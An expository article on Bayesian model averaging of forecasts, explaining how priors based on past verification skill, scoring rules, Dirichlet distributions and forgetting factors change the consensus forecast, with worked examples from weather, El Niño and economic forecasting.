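# Skill-based priors in Bayesian model averaging of forecasts, and how the prior changes the consensus

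## Ensembles, verification and what a model weight means

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines several forecasts of the same quantity into one consensus forecast. The forecaster uses a record of each model's past performance to give it a weight, then adds up the weighted forecasts. Each weight depends on how well the model accounts for the data and on a prior, which is how much the forecaster trusted the model before looking at those data. Weather forecasters, climate scientists, hydrologists and economists all use versions of BMA, but they do not all mean the same thing by a weight.

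The problem appears in an example from *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005), which uses five forecasts of the temperature at Packwood, Washington, made on 12 June 2000 for two days later. One weather model produced all five, each from a different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The past error in the table is the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) over a 25-day training period.

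| Source of the starting conditions | Forecast (K) | Past error (K) |
|---|---|---|
| AVN (US weather service) | 284.5 | 3.16 |
| ETA (US weather service) | 290.6 | 3.20 |
| NGM (US weather service) | 291.7 | 3.28 |
| GEM (Canadian weather service) | 290.0 | 3.42 |
| NOGAPS (US Navy) | 283.9 | 3.74 |

Two runs forecast about 11 °C and three forecast about 18 °C. One of the cold runs had the best record and the other had the worst, so the records alone do not settle which group to believe. The simple average, 288.1 K (about 15 °C), falls between the two groups. The observed temperature was 292.6 K (about 19 °C), warmer than all five forecasts, so no average of the uncorrected forecasts with positive weights could have reached it.

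### Ensembles and their track records

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, from several runs of one model, as at Packwood, or from several models. Seasonal forecasts of El Niño, the recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific, use both. In *The Strongest El Niño Ever*, Hausfather (2026) gathered 667 runs from 14 models in July 2026. The median forecast peak was 3.6 °C above normal, compared with a record of 2.75 °C in 2015–16, but one model's median was only 2.2 °C. Hausfather weighted the runs so that each model counted equally. Otherwise, a centre with the computing power for more runs would have had more influence on the median. Even a forecaster who would rather not weight anything therefore has to choose between equal weights for runs and equal weights for models.

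Hausfather also cautions that models can agree without being skillful. Forecasters already allow for this informally. The official US outlook for El Niño sometimes differs from the purely model-based one, partly because human forecasters may disagree with models that have known biases, according to IRI's *September 2026 Quick Look* (2026), a monthly summary from a climate institute at Columbia University. A skill-based prior is an attempt to quantify that kind of judgment using the models' past performance.

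The spread of an ensemble is usually too narrow to be read as a probability distribution. If the five Packwood-type runs and the outcome were all draws from one distribution, the outcome would fall within the range of the runs four times in six, or 67% of the time. Raftery and colleagues found that it fell within that range only 29% of the time across the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. They call a forecast calibrated when events it gives probability P happen a proportion P of the time, and sharp when its intervals are narrow. Both properties matter to people who act on forecasts. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, give the example of health authorities planning hospital capacity, who need to know how uncertain a forecast of case numbers is as well as its central value.

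Verification, the comparison of past forecasts with what happened, supplies a model's record. That record grows quickly for daily temperatures but slowly for El Niño, which returns only every two to seven years. The 2026 event was still strengthening when the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) came out on 12 November, so nobody could yet score July's forecasts of its peak. Modellers lengthen such records with hindcasts, which are forecasts made afterwards for past dates. They start today's model from the conditions of, say, 1 July 1997, run it forward without later observations, and compare the result with the winter that followed. Thirty such starts, one for each year, can give a year-old model a thirty-year record.

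The people who built the model knew how 1997 turned out, though, and may have tuned the model with it in mind. A record is out-of-sample only if nobody used its outcomes to build, fit or correct the model. A forecaster who estimates a model's average bias from thirty hindcasts, subtracts it, and then scores the same thirty will underestimate the error to expect in the next real forecast.

Cross-validation reduces that problem. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) describes it as fitting the model on part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest, which can be repeated for different splits. With thirty hindcasts, that can mean estimating the bias from 29 years, scoring the year left out, and repeating until every year has been left out once. This does not correct for earlier tuning of the model itself. The same check applies to weights, which will also look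 better on the record they were fitted to than on other data.

Projections for the end of the century cannot yet be checked against outcomes. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) describes a substitute called the perfect model test. The analyst removes one model from the ensemble, treats its output as the observations, and checks whether the remaining models, once weighted, predict it. Passing the test shows that the weights can predict another model's future, but whether they can predict the real one depends on how closely the models resemble the real climate.

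### Three ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecast gives 18 °C and 22 °C a probability of one half each, and the temperature turns out to be 22 °C.

- Squared error is the square of the gap between the mean forecast and the outcome. Here it is (20 − 22)² = 4, and lower is better.
- The log score is the logarithm of the probability, or density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. Here it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, and higher is better.
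- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the forecast's possible values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1, and lower is better.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the CRPS in this form:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

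where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast $P$ and $y$ is the outcome. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the subtracted term vanishes and the CRPS becomes the absolute error, as *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes. A reader moving between papers should check the sign of the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus in front of it, so that lower is better for every score in their review.

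The three scores can lead to very different judgments of the same forecast. If the temperature in the example had been 20 °C, the squared error would have been zero, a perfect score, even though the forecast gave 20 °C zero probability. The log score would have been minus infinity, and the CRPS would have stayed at 1.

A score is proper if forecasters can do no better on average than to state the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other distribution does worse. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that squared error is not strictly proper because it checks only the mean of the forecast. Any forecast with the right mean therefore gets the best expected score, even if the rest of its distribution is wrong. The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% gets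 an expected log score of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 by stating 70%, but only −0.76 by exaggerating to 90%.

Propriety guarantees that a forecaster with the true distribution scores best in the long run, but it does not determine how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Every real model is imperfect, so a forecaster who sets a prior from past scores has already made a substantial choice by picking the score.

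Skill measures a model's improvement over a reference forecast. For scores where lower is better, it is often calculated as one minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. In the evaluation by Raftery and colleagues, the reference was the average of all the temperatures in the dataset, which covered only the first half of 2000. Its root-mean-square error was 9.58 K, against 3.15 K for the AVN runs. Using squared errors, the AVN runs have a skill of 1 − 3.15²/9.58² = 0.89, and the NOGAPS runs, the weakest of the five, have 0.85. The reference was easy to beat because it was the same for every day and station between January and June. An average for each station and season would have given the models lower skill.

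### Bayes' rule for models

Bayes' rule gives each model a weight proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, the probability or density that it gives to the observed data. In Steel's notation, with models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ and data $y$, the weight of model $i$ is

$$P(M_i\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_{j}p(y\mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

and the consensus for a future value $y_f$ is the sum of the models' forecast distributions under those weights:

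$$p(y_f\mid y)=\sum_{i}p(y_f\mid y,M_i)\,P(M_i\mid y)$$

If a model has unknown parameters, $p(y\mid M_i)$ is the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over the model's prior on those parameters.

If two models have mean forecasts of 18 °C and 22 °C, and the data are twice as likely under the colder model, equal priors give weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a consensus mean of 19.3 °C. If the forecaster instead used the verification record to set priors of 0.2 for the colder model and 0.8 for the warmer, the weights would be 1/3 and 2/3 and the consensus mean 20.7 °C. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, since the posterior odds between two models are the prior odds times the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor.

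The Bayes factor can grow fast. A model's likelihood for a series of outcomes is the product of the densities it gave to each outcome in turn, given the earlier ones, so the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum of log scores. If a model's log score is higher than its rival's by 0.1 per outcome, the difference after fifty outcomes is 5, and the Bayes factor is e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The prior would have to favour the rival by 148 to 1 for the two models to end up with equal weight. Because the past record and the likelihood are both measured in log scores here, the outcomes behind a skill-based prior must not appear again in $y$, or the same successes count twice.

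The rule treats the models as rival hypotheses, one of which is right. Statisticians call the setting M-closed when the true model is in the set and M-open when it is not, and Steel considers M-open more realistic for economics. Some critics find it illogical to assign probabilities to models that everyone knows are false. Steel responds by reading the prior as a belief about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that generates the data. This reading makes the prior easier to state but doesn't change the formula, which will still usually put nearly all the weight on one model given enough data.

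### Three things called a weight

Work labelled BMA uses "weight" for three different quantities. A weight can be the probability that a model is the right one, which is what Bayes' rule above gives. It can be a mixture share, the fraction of outcomes that come from a model's distribution. Or it can be a coefficient in a weighted average fitted to observations.

In a hypothetical example, model A always forecasts 18 °C and model B always forecasts 22 °C, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 °C. Over 100 days, the temperature is 18 °C on 60 days and 22 °C on 40.

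| What the weight is | Weights of A and B | Consensus for the next day | What the prior covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the right model | almost 1, almost 0 | one peak at 18 °C | models |
| Mixture share | 0.6, 0.4 | two peaks, at 18 °C and 22 °C | weight vectors |
| Fitted coefficient | 0.6, 0.4 | one broad peak at 19.6 °C | weight vectors |

Each 4-degree miss lowers a model's log-likelihood by 8. A misses 40 times and B 60 times, so A's log-likelihood ends up 160 higher, and from equal priors the odds in its favor are e¹⁶⁰ to 1. Bayes' rule therefore gives A a probability of almost 1, even though A was wrong on two days in five. The mixture allows a different model to be right each day, so its weights settle at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the proportions of days on which each was right. The fitted average has the same weights, but it forecasts a temperature that never occurred,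 with an error of nearly 2 °C.

If all 100 days are instead 20 °C, A and B are equally wrong every day, so the model probabilities stay at their prior values. The record doesn't determine the mixture's shares either, because any pair of shares fits it equally well. The fitted average has weights of one half each and forecasts every day exactly.

The form of the prior depends on what a model weight means. If the weight is the probability that the model is right, the prior is one number per model, and the numbers sum to one. If the weight is a mixture share or a coefficient, it is an unknown quantity to estimate, so its prior is a probability distribution over every possible set of weights, such as 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.5 and 0.5 for two models.

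The weights in Raftery and colleagues' method are mixture shares, because the fitting procedure lets the best ensemble member differ by place and time. They describe each weight as the probability that a forecast is the best one in the ensemble, which sounds like the probability of being the right model. They estimate the weights from recent data, without a prior over weight vectors.

Fitted coefficients have an older history in economics, where the usual name is forecast combination. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the "optimal" weights to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 chose them to minimise the variance of the combined error. For unbiased forecasts whose errors have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights are

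$$w=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\,\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Two forecasts with unrelated errors of variance 1 and 4 get 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.2 does not mean that the weaker forecast has a one-in-five chance of being right. It is the amount of that forecast which best cancels the other's errors, and when errors are strongly correlated the formula can even return a negative weight, which no probability could be.

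### Judging models singly or together

Grusdt and colleagues sort the methods of climate science by what the analyst holds up against the observations. In individual performance weighting, each model faces the data alone, and its weight is proportional to $P(Y\mid M_i)\,P(M_i)$. In ensemble performance weighting, the analyst forms the weighted average $M_*=\sum_i w_iM_i$ and asks how well that average accounts for the data:

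$$P(w\mid Y,M)\propto P(Y\mid M_*)\,P(w)$$

Individual weighting returns a single set of weights, while ensemble weighting returns a distribution over sets of weights. An analyst can use that distribution to carry the uncertainty about the weights into the forecast, or can report the mean weights. Climate scientists often call ensemble weighting BMA, a habit the authors trace to the 2005 work on temperature forecasts, but in statistics BMA means individual weighting, which judges each model alone.

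The forecasts for Packwood show how much weights based on each member's own record can differ from weights fitted jointly. Raftery and colleagues first corrected each forecast for its past bias. One individual rule that Grusdt and colleagues mention makes each weight proportional to one over the member's mean squared error. Applied to the corrected forecasts, it gives nearly even weights: 0.22 for AVN, 0.21 for ETA, 0.21 for NGM, 0.19 for GEM and 0.17 for NOGAPS. The jointly fitted mixture weights were 0.38, 0.27, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.08, in the same order. NGM had the third-best record but got only 0.03 because its forecasts nearly duplicated those of ETA. That weight reflects how little NGM added to the others, so reading it as a grade would misjudge the model. The consensus mean is 289.1 K under the individual rule and 288.4 K under the mixture.

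### The Dirichlet distribution

A prior over weight vectors needs a distribution whose every draw is a set of positive numbers that sum to one. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each of the $N$ models, and its density is

$$p(w)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{N}w_i^{\alpha_i-1}$$

If the parameters sum to $\alpha_0$, the weight of model $i$ has mean $m_i=\alpha_i/\alpha_0$ and variance $m_i(1-m_i)/(\alpha_0+1)$. The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the mean weights, and their sum, the concentration, determines how closely the weights cluster around those means. For example, parameters of 1, 4 and 5 give mean weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the second weight has a standard deviation of 0.15. Multiplying the parameters by 10 leaves the means unchanged and reduces that standard deviation to 0.05.

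A forecaster who wants to include past skill in this way has to choose the prior's means and its concentration. The means can follow the verification record. The concentration sets how much weight that record gets relative to new data, and a ranking of the models by skill does not determine it.

Equal parameters give every model a mean weight of $1/N$ at any concentration, but they describe different beliefs depending on their size. When all of them are 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Below 1, the distribution favours sets that put most of the weight on a few models. As the parameters shrink toward zero, Grusdt and colleagues note, nearly all the weight in each draw goes to a single model. In that limit the weighted average always equals one of the models, and the prior mean $m_i$ is the probability that it is model $i$. The prior over weight vectors is then a prior over models,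 and the posterior is the one that Bayes' rule gives.

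## Setting the prior from the verification record

The argument for a skill-based prior is that a model's track record contains information that an equal prior ignores. Suppose two models have forecast a region's winter rainfall for thirty years, and model A's mean squared error is a quarter of model B's. The next winter, the observed rainfall is 1.5 times as likely under B as under A. A forecaster who starts from equal priors and counts only that winter gives B a weight of 0.6, despite A's better record over thirty years. If the priors are instead inversely proportional to the squared errors, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, A still has a weight of 0.73 after that winter.

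The argument for setting the prior from past scores is strongest where outcomes arrive slowly, as with El Niño, because new data then take years to correct a poor prior. An equal prior is also a choice that needs justification. In hydrology, *Improved runoff forecasting based on time-varying model averaging method and deep learning* notes that the prior probabilities greatly affect BMA results and that there is no common standard for setting them, so subjective factors influence the choice. Other people can at least check and repeat a rule that computes the prior from past scores.

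The main objection to a skill-based prior is that nobody knows a model's skill exactly. Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick (2024), in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, call weighting by proven skill intuitive and theoretically sound, but add that methods that assume equal skill have performed well in practice, particularly with few past data. One explanation they mention is that estimating skill introduces errors. A good method for turning a verification record into a prior therefore has to use the information in the record without treating every difference between the models as a real difference in skill.

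### From past scores to prior weights

The oldest recipe sets the priors by one over the mean squared error, the rule that gave nearly even weights at Packwood. Wang and colleagues trace it to Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, which offered it for cases where the record is too short to estimate how the models' errors are related. Stock and Watson later generalised it with a power $k$:

$$P(M_i)\propto \left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}_i}\right)^{k}$$

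Each model's prior can be set in proportion to the inverse of its mean squared error, raised to a chosen power. A power of 0 gives equal priors. For two models with mean squared errors of 1 and 4, the better one gets a prior of 0.67 at a power of one half, 0.8 at a power of 1 and 0.94 at a power of 2. Bates and Granger proposed using only the most recent errors, or giving older ones less weight. Both changes help when the models' relative skill shifts over time, but otherwise they make the weights noisier.

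This recipe ignores the length of the record. A fourfold difference in squared error produces the same prior whether it comes from three outcomes or three hundred, although such a difference could easily arise by luck over three outcomes.

A prior based on the log score does depend on the length of the record, because the scores add up. The forecaster sums each model's log scores over the $n$ past outcomes, multiplies the sum by a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and takes the exponential:

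$$P(M_i)\propto \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_t)\Big)$$

Here $p_i(y_t)$ is the probability or density that model $i$ gave to outcome $t$ before it happened. Multiplying the sum by $\eta$ raises the model's likelihood to the power $\eta$. The priors are equal when $\eta = 0$, and the forecaster trusts the record fully when $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 1$, a lead of 0.1 per outcome over fifty outcomes again gives odds of 148 to 1. The odds fall to 12 to 1 with $\eta = 0.5$ and to 1.6 to 1 with $\eta = 0.1$.

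The power effectively discounts the sample size, so at 0.1 the fifty outcomes count as five. Some discount is justified because errors in successive months tend to be similar, so fifty months provide fewer than fifty independent tests. The modellers may also have tuned the model to the years in the record, or changed it since. These reasons don't determine an exact value for $\eta$, so in practice a forecaster would try several values and see which gives the best combined forecasts of later outcomes.

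The log score also heavily penalizes a model for giving near-zero probability to an outcome that then occurs, so one such forecast can outweigh years of good scores. Some forecasters will want this, but with a short record the prior may then depend mostly on one bad forecast.

### Counting how often each model did best

In 1975 the decision theorist Derek Bunn proposed a recipe that needs no error sizes at all. The forecaster counts how often each model came closest to the outcome and adds those counts to the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. If model $i$ starts with parameter $\alpha_i$ and does best on $n_i$ of $n$ occasions, its new mean weight is

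$$\frac{\alpha_i+n_i}{\alpha_0+n}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the starting parameters. With two models that start at 1 each, a model that wins seven times out of ten gets (1 + 7)/(2 + 10) = 0.67. If both had started at 20, it would get (20 + 7)/(40 + 10) = 0.54.

Bunn interpreted a model's weight as the probability that it will do best on the next occasion, not the probability that it is true. As Bessler and Chamberlain (1986) explain in *On Bayesian Composite Forecasting*, an economist may expect a simple extrapolation of past prices to beat a detailed model of supply and demand, yet still believe that the detailed model describes the market better. Under Bunn's interpretation, the economist can give the extrapolation more weight without believing it is the truer model.

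Bessler and Chamberlain tested the method on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US hog prices that the University of Missouri and Purdue University made from 1976 to 1984. Missouri's mean squared error was 14.20 and Purdue's was 19.14. Missouri's forecasts were closer in 19 quarters and Purdue's in 16, with one tie. The two economists started from equal weights, varied the starting parameters, and updated the weights every quarter. They also combined Missouri's forecasts with a deliberately bad one, which repeated the price from late 1975 for all nine years and had a mean squared error of 80.50.

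| Starting parameters | Error, Missouri with Purdue | Error, Missouri with constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 15.56 | 12.83 |
| 10 and 10 | 14.93 | 15.97 |
| 80 and 80 | 14.64 | 21.25 |
| 200 and 200 | 14.61 | 22.25 |

With two competent forecasters, the combination improved as larger starting parameters reduced the influence of the record. The win counts were nearly even, so weights that followed them closely mostly reflected luck. With the constant forecast, smaller starting parameters did better, because large ones kept half the weight on a forecast that deserved little. Bessler and Chamberlain suggest strong priors when the user is confident that both forecasts are competent, and weak priors when one is suspect. The evidence covers 36 quarters of one price, and none of the Missouri–Purdue combinations in the table beat Missouri alone.

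Counting wins ignores how large each win or loss was. A model that wins nine times narrowly and loses once badly gets most of the weight. This made little difference in the hog data, where Missouri's share of the decided quarters was 0.54 and weighting by inverse squared error would have given it 0.57.

A larger problem is that all these methods score each model separately. Suppose the outcome is always 20, A always forecasts 19, and B always forecasts 21.1. A is always closer, so Bunn's method moves nearly all the weight to it, yet the simple average of the two misses by only 0.05, compared with 1 for A.

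### Allowing for correlated errors

In 1981 Robert Winkler treated the models' errors as jointly normal and arrived at weights of the same form as Bates and Granger's minimum-variance weights. For two models whose errors have standard deviations $v_1$ and $v_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the weight of the first is

$$s_1=\frac{v_2^2-\rho v_1v_2}{v_1^2+v_2^2-2\rho v_1v_2}$$

If the two models' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the better model gets a weight of 0.8 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.875 at a correlation of 0.25, and 1 at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.7, its weight is 1.18 and the other model's is −0.18. The weaker model helps only by cancelling the better one's errors, and it can cancel less when their errors are more alike. A Dirichlet prior does not allow negative weights, so the forecaster would have to set the weaker model's weight to zero or assume a lower correlation.

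Fifty models have 50 error variances and 1,225 correlations, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen outcomes. Clemen and Winkler (1986) found that simpler methods did better even with four models. They combined forecasts of US national product from four econometric models and got the best results from the simple average, weights that ignored correlation, and a Bayesian method whose prior treated the forecasters as interchangeable.

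Soule and colleagues propose common-correlation weights as a compromise. They keep a separate error variance for each model but assume the same correlation for every pair, which reduces the 1,275 unknowns to 51. But the weights then cannot reflect that two models in an otherwise varied group are near copies of each other.

### When the prior is only an earlier round of updating

A prior based on the log score at full strength turns out to be ordinary BMA under another name. Suppose the forecaster splits the data into an earlier record $y_1$ and newer data $y_2$, and starts from equal priors. A full-strength prior is then proportional to the likelihood of the record, $p(y_1\mid M_i)$, and Bayes' rule gives

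$$P(M_i\mid y_1,y_2)\propto p(y_2\mid y_1,M_i)\,p(y_1\mid M_i)=p(y_1,y_2\mid M_i)$$

The right-hand side is the weight that BMA gives when it starts from equal priors and all the data go into the likelihood. If the record favours A by 4 to 1 and the newer data favour it by 3 to 1, the final odds are 12 to 1, wherever the forecaster splits the data. The same is true of Bunn's counts, where 20 wins in 30 followed by 5 in 10 give the same weights as 25 in 40.

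This weakens the opening argument. Using equal priors discards the verification record only if the forecaster also leaves it out of the likelihood, as in the rainfall example. A forecaster who starts with equal priors and includes all thirty-one winters in the likelihood still uses the whole record.

A skill-based prior therefore changes the result only when the record has a different weight from the new data. The simplest case is a discount, with $\eta$ below 1.

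Another option is to use a different score, which can change the prior more than forecasters might expect. Suppose two models have mean squared errors of 9 and 10 over 100 days, and both state normally distributed errors with a variance of 9.5. Their log-likelihoods differ by 100 × (10 − 9)/(2 × 9.5) = 5.3, or odds of about 190 to 1. The inverse-error prior gives odds of only 10 to 9. To get the same odds from the log score, the forecaster would have to set $\eta$ at 0.02, which gives 100 days of evidence the weight of two. Forecasters may therefore discount the record heavily without realizing it if they choose the inverse-error prior because it seems the natural way to read the record.

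In the remaining case, the record comes from another variable, place or lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). A hydrologist may have ten years of forecasts for one river and a single season for its neighbour. The likelihood for the neighbour covers only that season, but the ten years can still inform the prior. How much those years should count depends on how well skill on one river carries over to the other, which the hydrologist has to judge or estimate from pairs of rivers with long records. This is probably the best use of a skill-based prior, because the evidence would otherwise go unused.

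### Using the same evidence twice

Suppose again that a record favours A by 4 to 1. The forecaster uses it to set priors of 0.8 and 0.2, then computes the likelihood from a dataset that still contains the same outcomes. This counts the same evidence twice. The odds become 4 times 4, or 16 to 1, and A's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.94 although nobody has observed anything new. The error grows with the strength of the evidence, so odds of 148 to 1 would become about 22,000 to 1.

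A forecaster can easily use the same years in both the prior and the likelihood without noticing. The prior may come from an agency's table of model skill that covers those years, or from the opinions of colleagues who watched the models in those seasons. Discounting the record in the prior reduces the double counting but doesn't eliminate it. If the prior uses the record at a power of one half and the likelihood then uses it in full, the total power is 1.5, and odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1.

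The remedy is to give each outcome only one job. Eklund and Karlsson (2007), in *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging Using Predictive Measures*, apply that principle to the fitting of the models as well. The forecaster divides the data into a training sample $y^*$ and a hold-out sample $\tilde y$, uses the training sample to estimate each model's parameters, and bases the weights on the predictive likelihood, which is the density that the trained model gives to the hold-out sample:

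$$w_i\propto p(\tilde y\mid y^*,M_i)\,P(M_i)$$

The forecaster can then re-estimate the parameters from all the data before making the forecast. A longer hold-out sample makes the weights more stable but leaves less data for training.

The marginal likelihood in ordinary BMA doesn't count anything twice, but it is sensitive to vague priors on the parameters. If a forecaster knows very little about a coefficient, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 may seem as reasonable as one with 1,000. Once the model has some data, its forecasts are almost identical under either prior, but its marginal likelihood is about 100 times lower under the wider one, because that prior puts so little density near the values that fit. Steel warns that BMA weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions and that larger samples do not remove the problem. The predictive likelihood mostly avoids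 it because the training sample turns the vague prior into an informed one before scoring starts. Eklund and Karlsson argue that the predictive likelihood protects better against overfitting in this situation, and they found support for it in simulations and in forecasts of Swedish inflation.

A skill-based prior adds a third block of data to this scheme. With sixty quarters, the forecaster might estimate the parameters from the first thirty, set the prior from forecasts of the next fifteen, and compute the likelihood from the last fifteen. If the prior counts the middle block at full strength, the last two blocks act as a single hold-out sample of thirty quarters, so the extra split is useful only if the forecaster wants the middle block to count for less.

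The hold-out forecasts should also have the same lead time as the forecasts being combined. Gerard and Nimark, in *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, used predictive-likelihood weights to combine three kinds of model for Australian output growth, inflation and interest rates. At short lead times, most of the weight went to a Bayesian vector autoregression, which predicts several series from their own past values. At longer lead times, a factor model, which condenses many series into a few common movements, did better. A prior taken from the short-range record would have favoured the wrong model for the longer forecasts.

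### Yesterday's weights as today's prior

Forecasters who update after every outcome avoid double counting without splitting the data, because each outcome is used only once. The posterior after one outcome becomes the prior for the next. Bayes' rule does not discount old outcomes, so a model that was best for ten years keeps its lead long after it has stopped being best.

Dynamic model averaging adds forgetting. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed it for predictions in a steel-rolling mill, where the model that fits best can change during operation. In principle, the forecaster would need the probability of switching from each model to every other, which for twenty models means a table of 400 numbers. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler replace the table with a single forgetting factor $\alpha$, slightly below one.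 Before each new outcome, the forecaster raises the old weights to that power and rescales them to sum to one:

$$\pi_{t\mid t-1,k}=\frac{\pi_{t-1\mid t-1,k}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_{l}\pi_{t-1\mid t-1,l}^{\,\alpha}}$$

At a factor of 0.95, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.79 and 0.21. Bayes' rule then updates them with the new outcome. As *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) explains, performance $i$ periods ago is weighted by $\alpha^i$, and a factor of 1 gives ordinary BMA. Each day's prior is therefore a skill-based prior that uses the log score and discounts older scores more. A score loses half its influence in 13 or 14 periods at a factor of 0.95, and in 69 periods at 0.99.

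Forgetting also limits how much the weights can differ. Suppose one model scores 0.1 higher than another on every outcome. Under ordinary BMA, its odds grow without limit. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the log odds level off at 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1 and a weight of 0.88. With a factor of 0.99, they level off at 10, or odds of 22,000 to 1. Raising the factor from 0.95 to 0.99 can therefore change the consensus from a blend to almost entirely one model.

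*Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) reports that the usual advice is to set the factor at or very near one, but it also shows that the factor alone doesn't determine how quickly the weights adapt. In a simulation with three models, the best model changed more than once. Even with a factor of 0.9, a model that had performed badly for long enough had a weight too close to zero to recover in time after the second change. Adding a small constant to every weight solved the problem. After the first change, the weights adapted faster with a factor of 0.99 and a constant of about 0.0003 than with a factor of 0.9 and a constant of practically zero.

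Stronger forgetting helps only where conditions keep changing. In *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025), dynamic model averaging with very low forgetting factors did well on two highly unstable datasets, but on three others it did worse than methods that choose the weights for the combined forecast directly. The paper likens strong forgetting to a sliding window that drops old data, and notes that it loses many of the statistical properties of BMA.

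The US National Weather Service has tried a different kind of forgetting. Veenhuis (2012), in *Decaying Average BMA*, starts from the mixture weights of the 2005 temperature method and updates them daily. When an observation arrives, the forecaster multiplies each model's old weight by the density that the model gave to the observation, and divides by the total. The result, $z_k$, is the share of the credit for that day. The new weight is

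$$w_k^{\text{new}}=0.95\,w_k^{\text{old}}+0.05\,z_k$$

In Veenhuis's example, the products for two models are 0.005 and 0.020, so the first model gets 0.005/0.025 = 0.2 of the credit. If its old weight was 0.8, the new one is 0.77. Bayes' rule for model probabilities would have moved the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 in one day. The decaying average moves much less because its weights are mixture shares, and one day provides little evidence of how often each model does best.

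The rule also has an exact Bayesian interpretation. If the forecaster's prior each morning is a Dirichlet distribution with yesterday's weights as its mean and a concentration of 19, the posterior mean after one observation is (19 × old weight + credit)/20, which is the formula above. This is Bunn's method with fractional wins, except that the forecaster resets the concentration to 19 every day, whereas Bunn would let it grow, so old evidence gradually loses influence.

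The method is practical for a system that has to issue forecasts around the clock because it needs only about three days of stored data and no iterative fitting, which can take an unpredictable amount of time or fail to converge. In *A Practical Model Blending Technique Based on Bayesian Model Averaging*, Veenhuis (2014) tested it on 1,500 days of artificial data for which the correct weight was 0.8. The estimate stayed close to that value and was smoother than the one from the original method with a 50-day training period. Veenhuis also reports that on real temperature forecasts the weighted mean was more accurate than the equally weighted one.

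### Combining the record with the spread of current forecasts

The most detailed recent test of a prior built from past performance comes from Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. They combine the record with a second source of information, the distance of each current forecast from the others. Let $\mu_i$ be the current forecast of expert or model $i$, $\bar\mu$ the average of all the forecasts, and $s_i$ a weight computed from the record. In its simplest version, the method chooses the weights $w_i$ that minimise

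$$\sum_i w_i^2(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2+\lambda\sum_i s_i\log\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left-hand sum takes weight away from forecasts far from the average. The right-hand sum pulls the weights toward $s_i$ with strength $\lambda$. This sum comes from a Dirichlet prior with parameters $1+\lambda s_i/2$. The most likely weights under that prior are the $s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets how concentrated the prior is around them.

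Suppose three economists forecast growth of 2%, 3% and 7%, and have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 based on their records. With $\lambda$ at 2, the method gives the following results.

| Basis of the weights | Weight on 2% | Weight on 3% | Weight on 7% | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| Record only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5.2% |
| Distance from the average only | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 3.1% |
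| Both | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 3.8% |

The economist with the best record also has the most extreme forecast. Weighting forecasts only by their distance from the others would give this one almost no weight. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may reflect valuable private information, and setting the prior from the economist's record keeps some weight on the forecast.

This differs from standard BMA because no new outcome revises the prior. The forecaster must set the weights before the outcome is observed, so Su and colleagues treat the outcome as missing data. They average the log posterior over the outcomes that the combined forecast makes likely, and choose the weights that maximize this average. A forecast can therefore lose weight just because it disagrees with the others. This makes sense if the forecasts are independent draws around the right value, as the derivation assumes,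 but it would do harm if most of them shared the same error.

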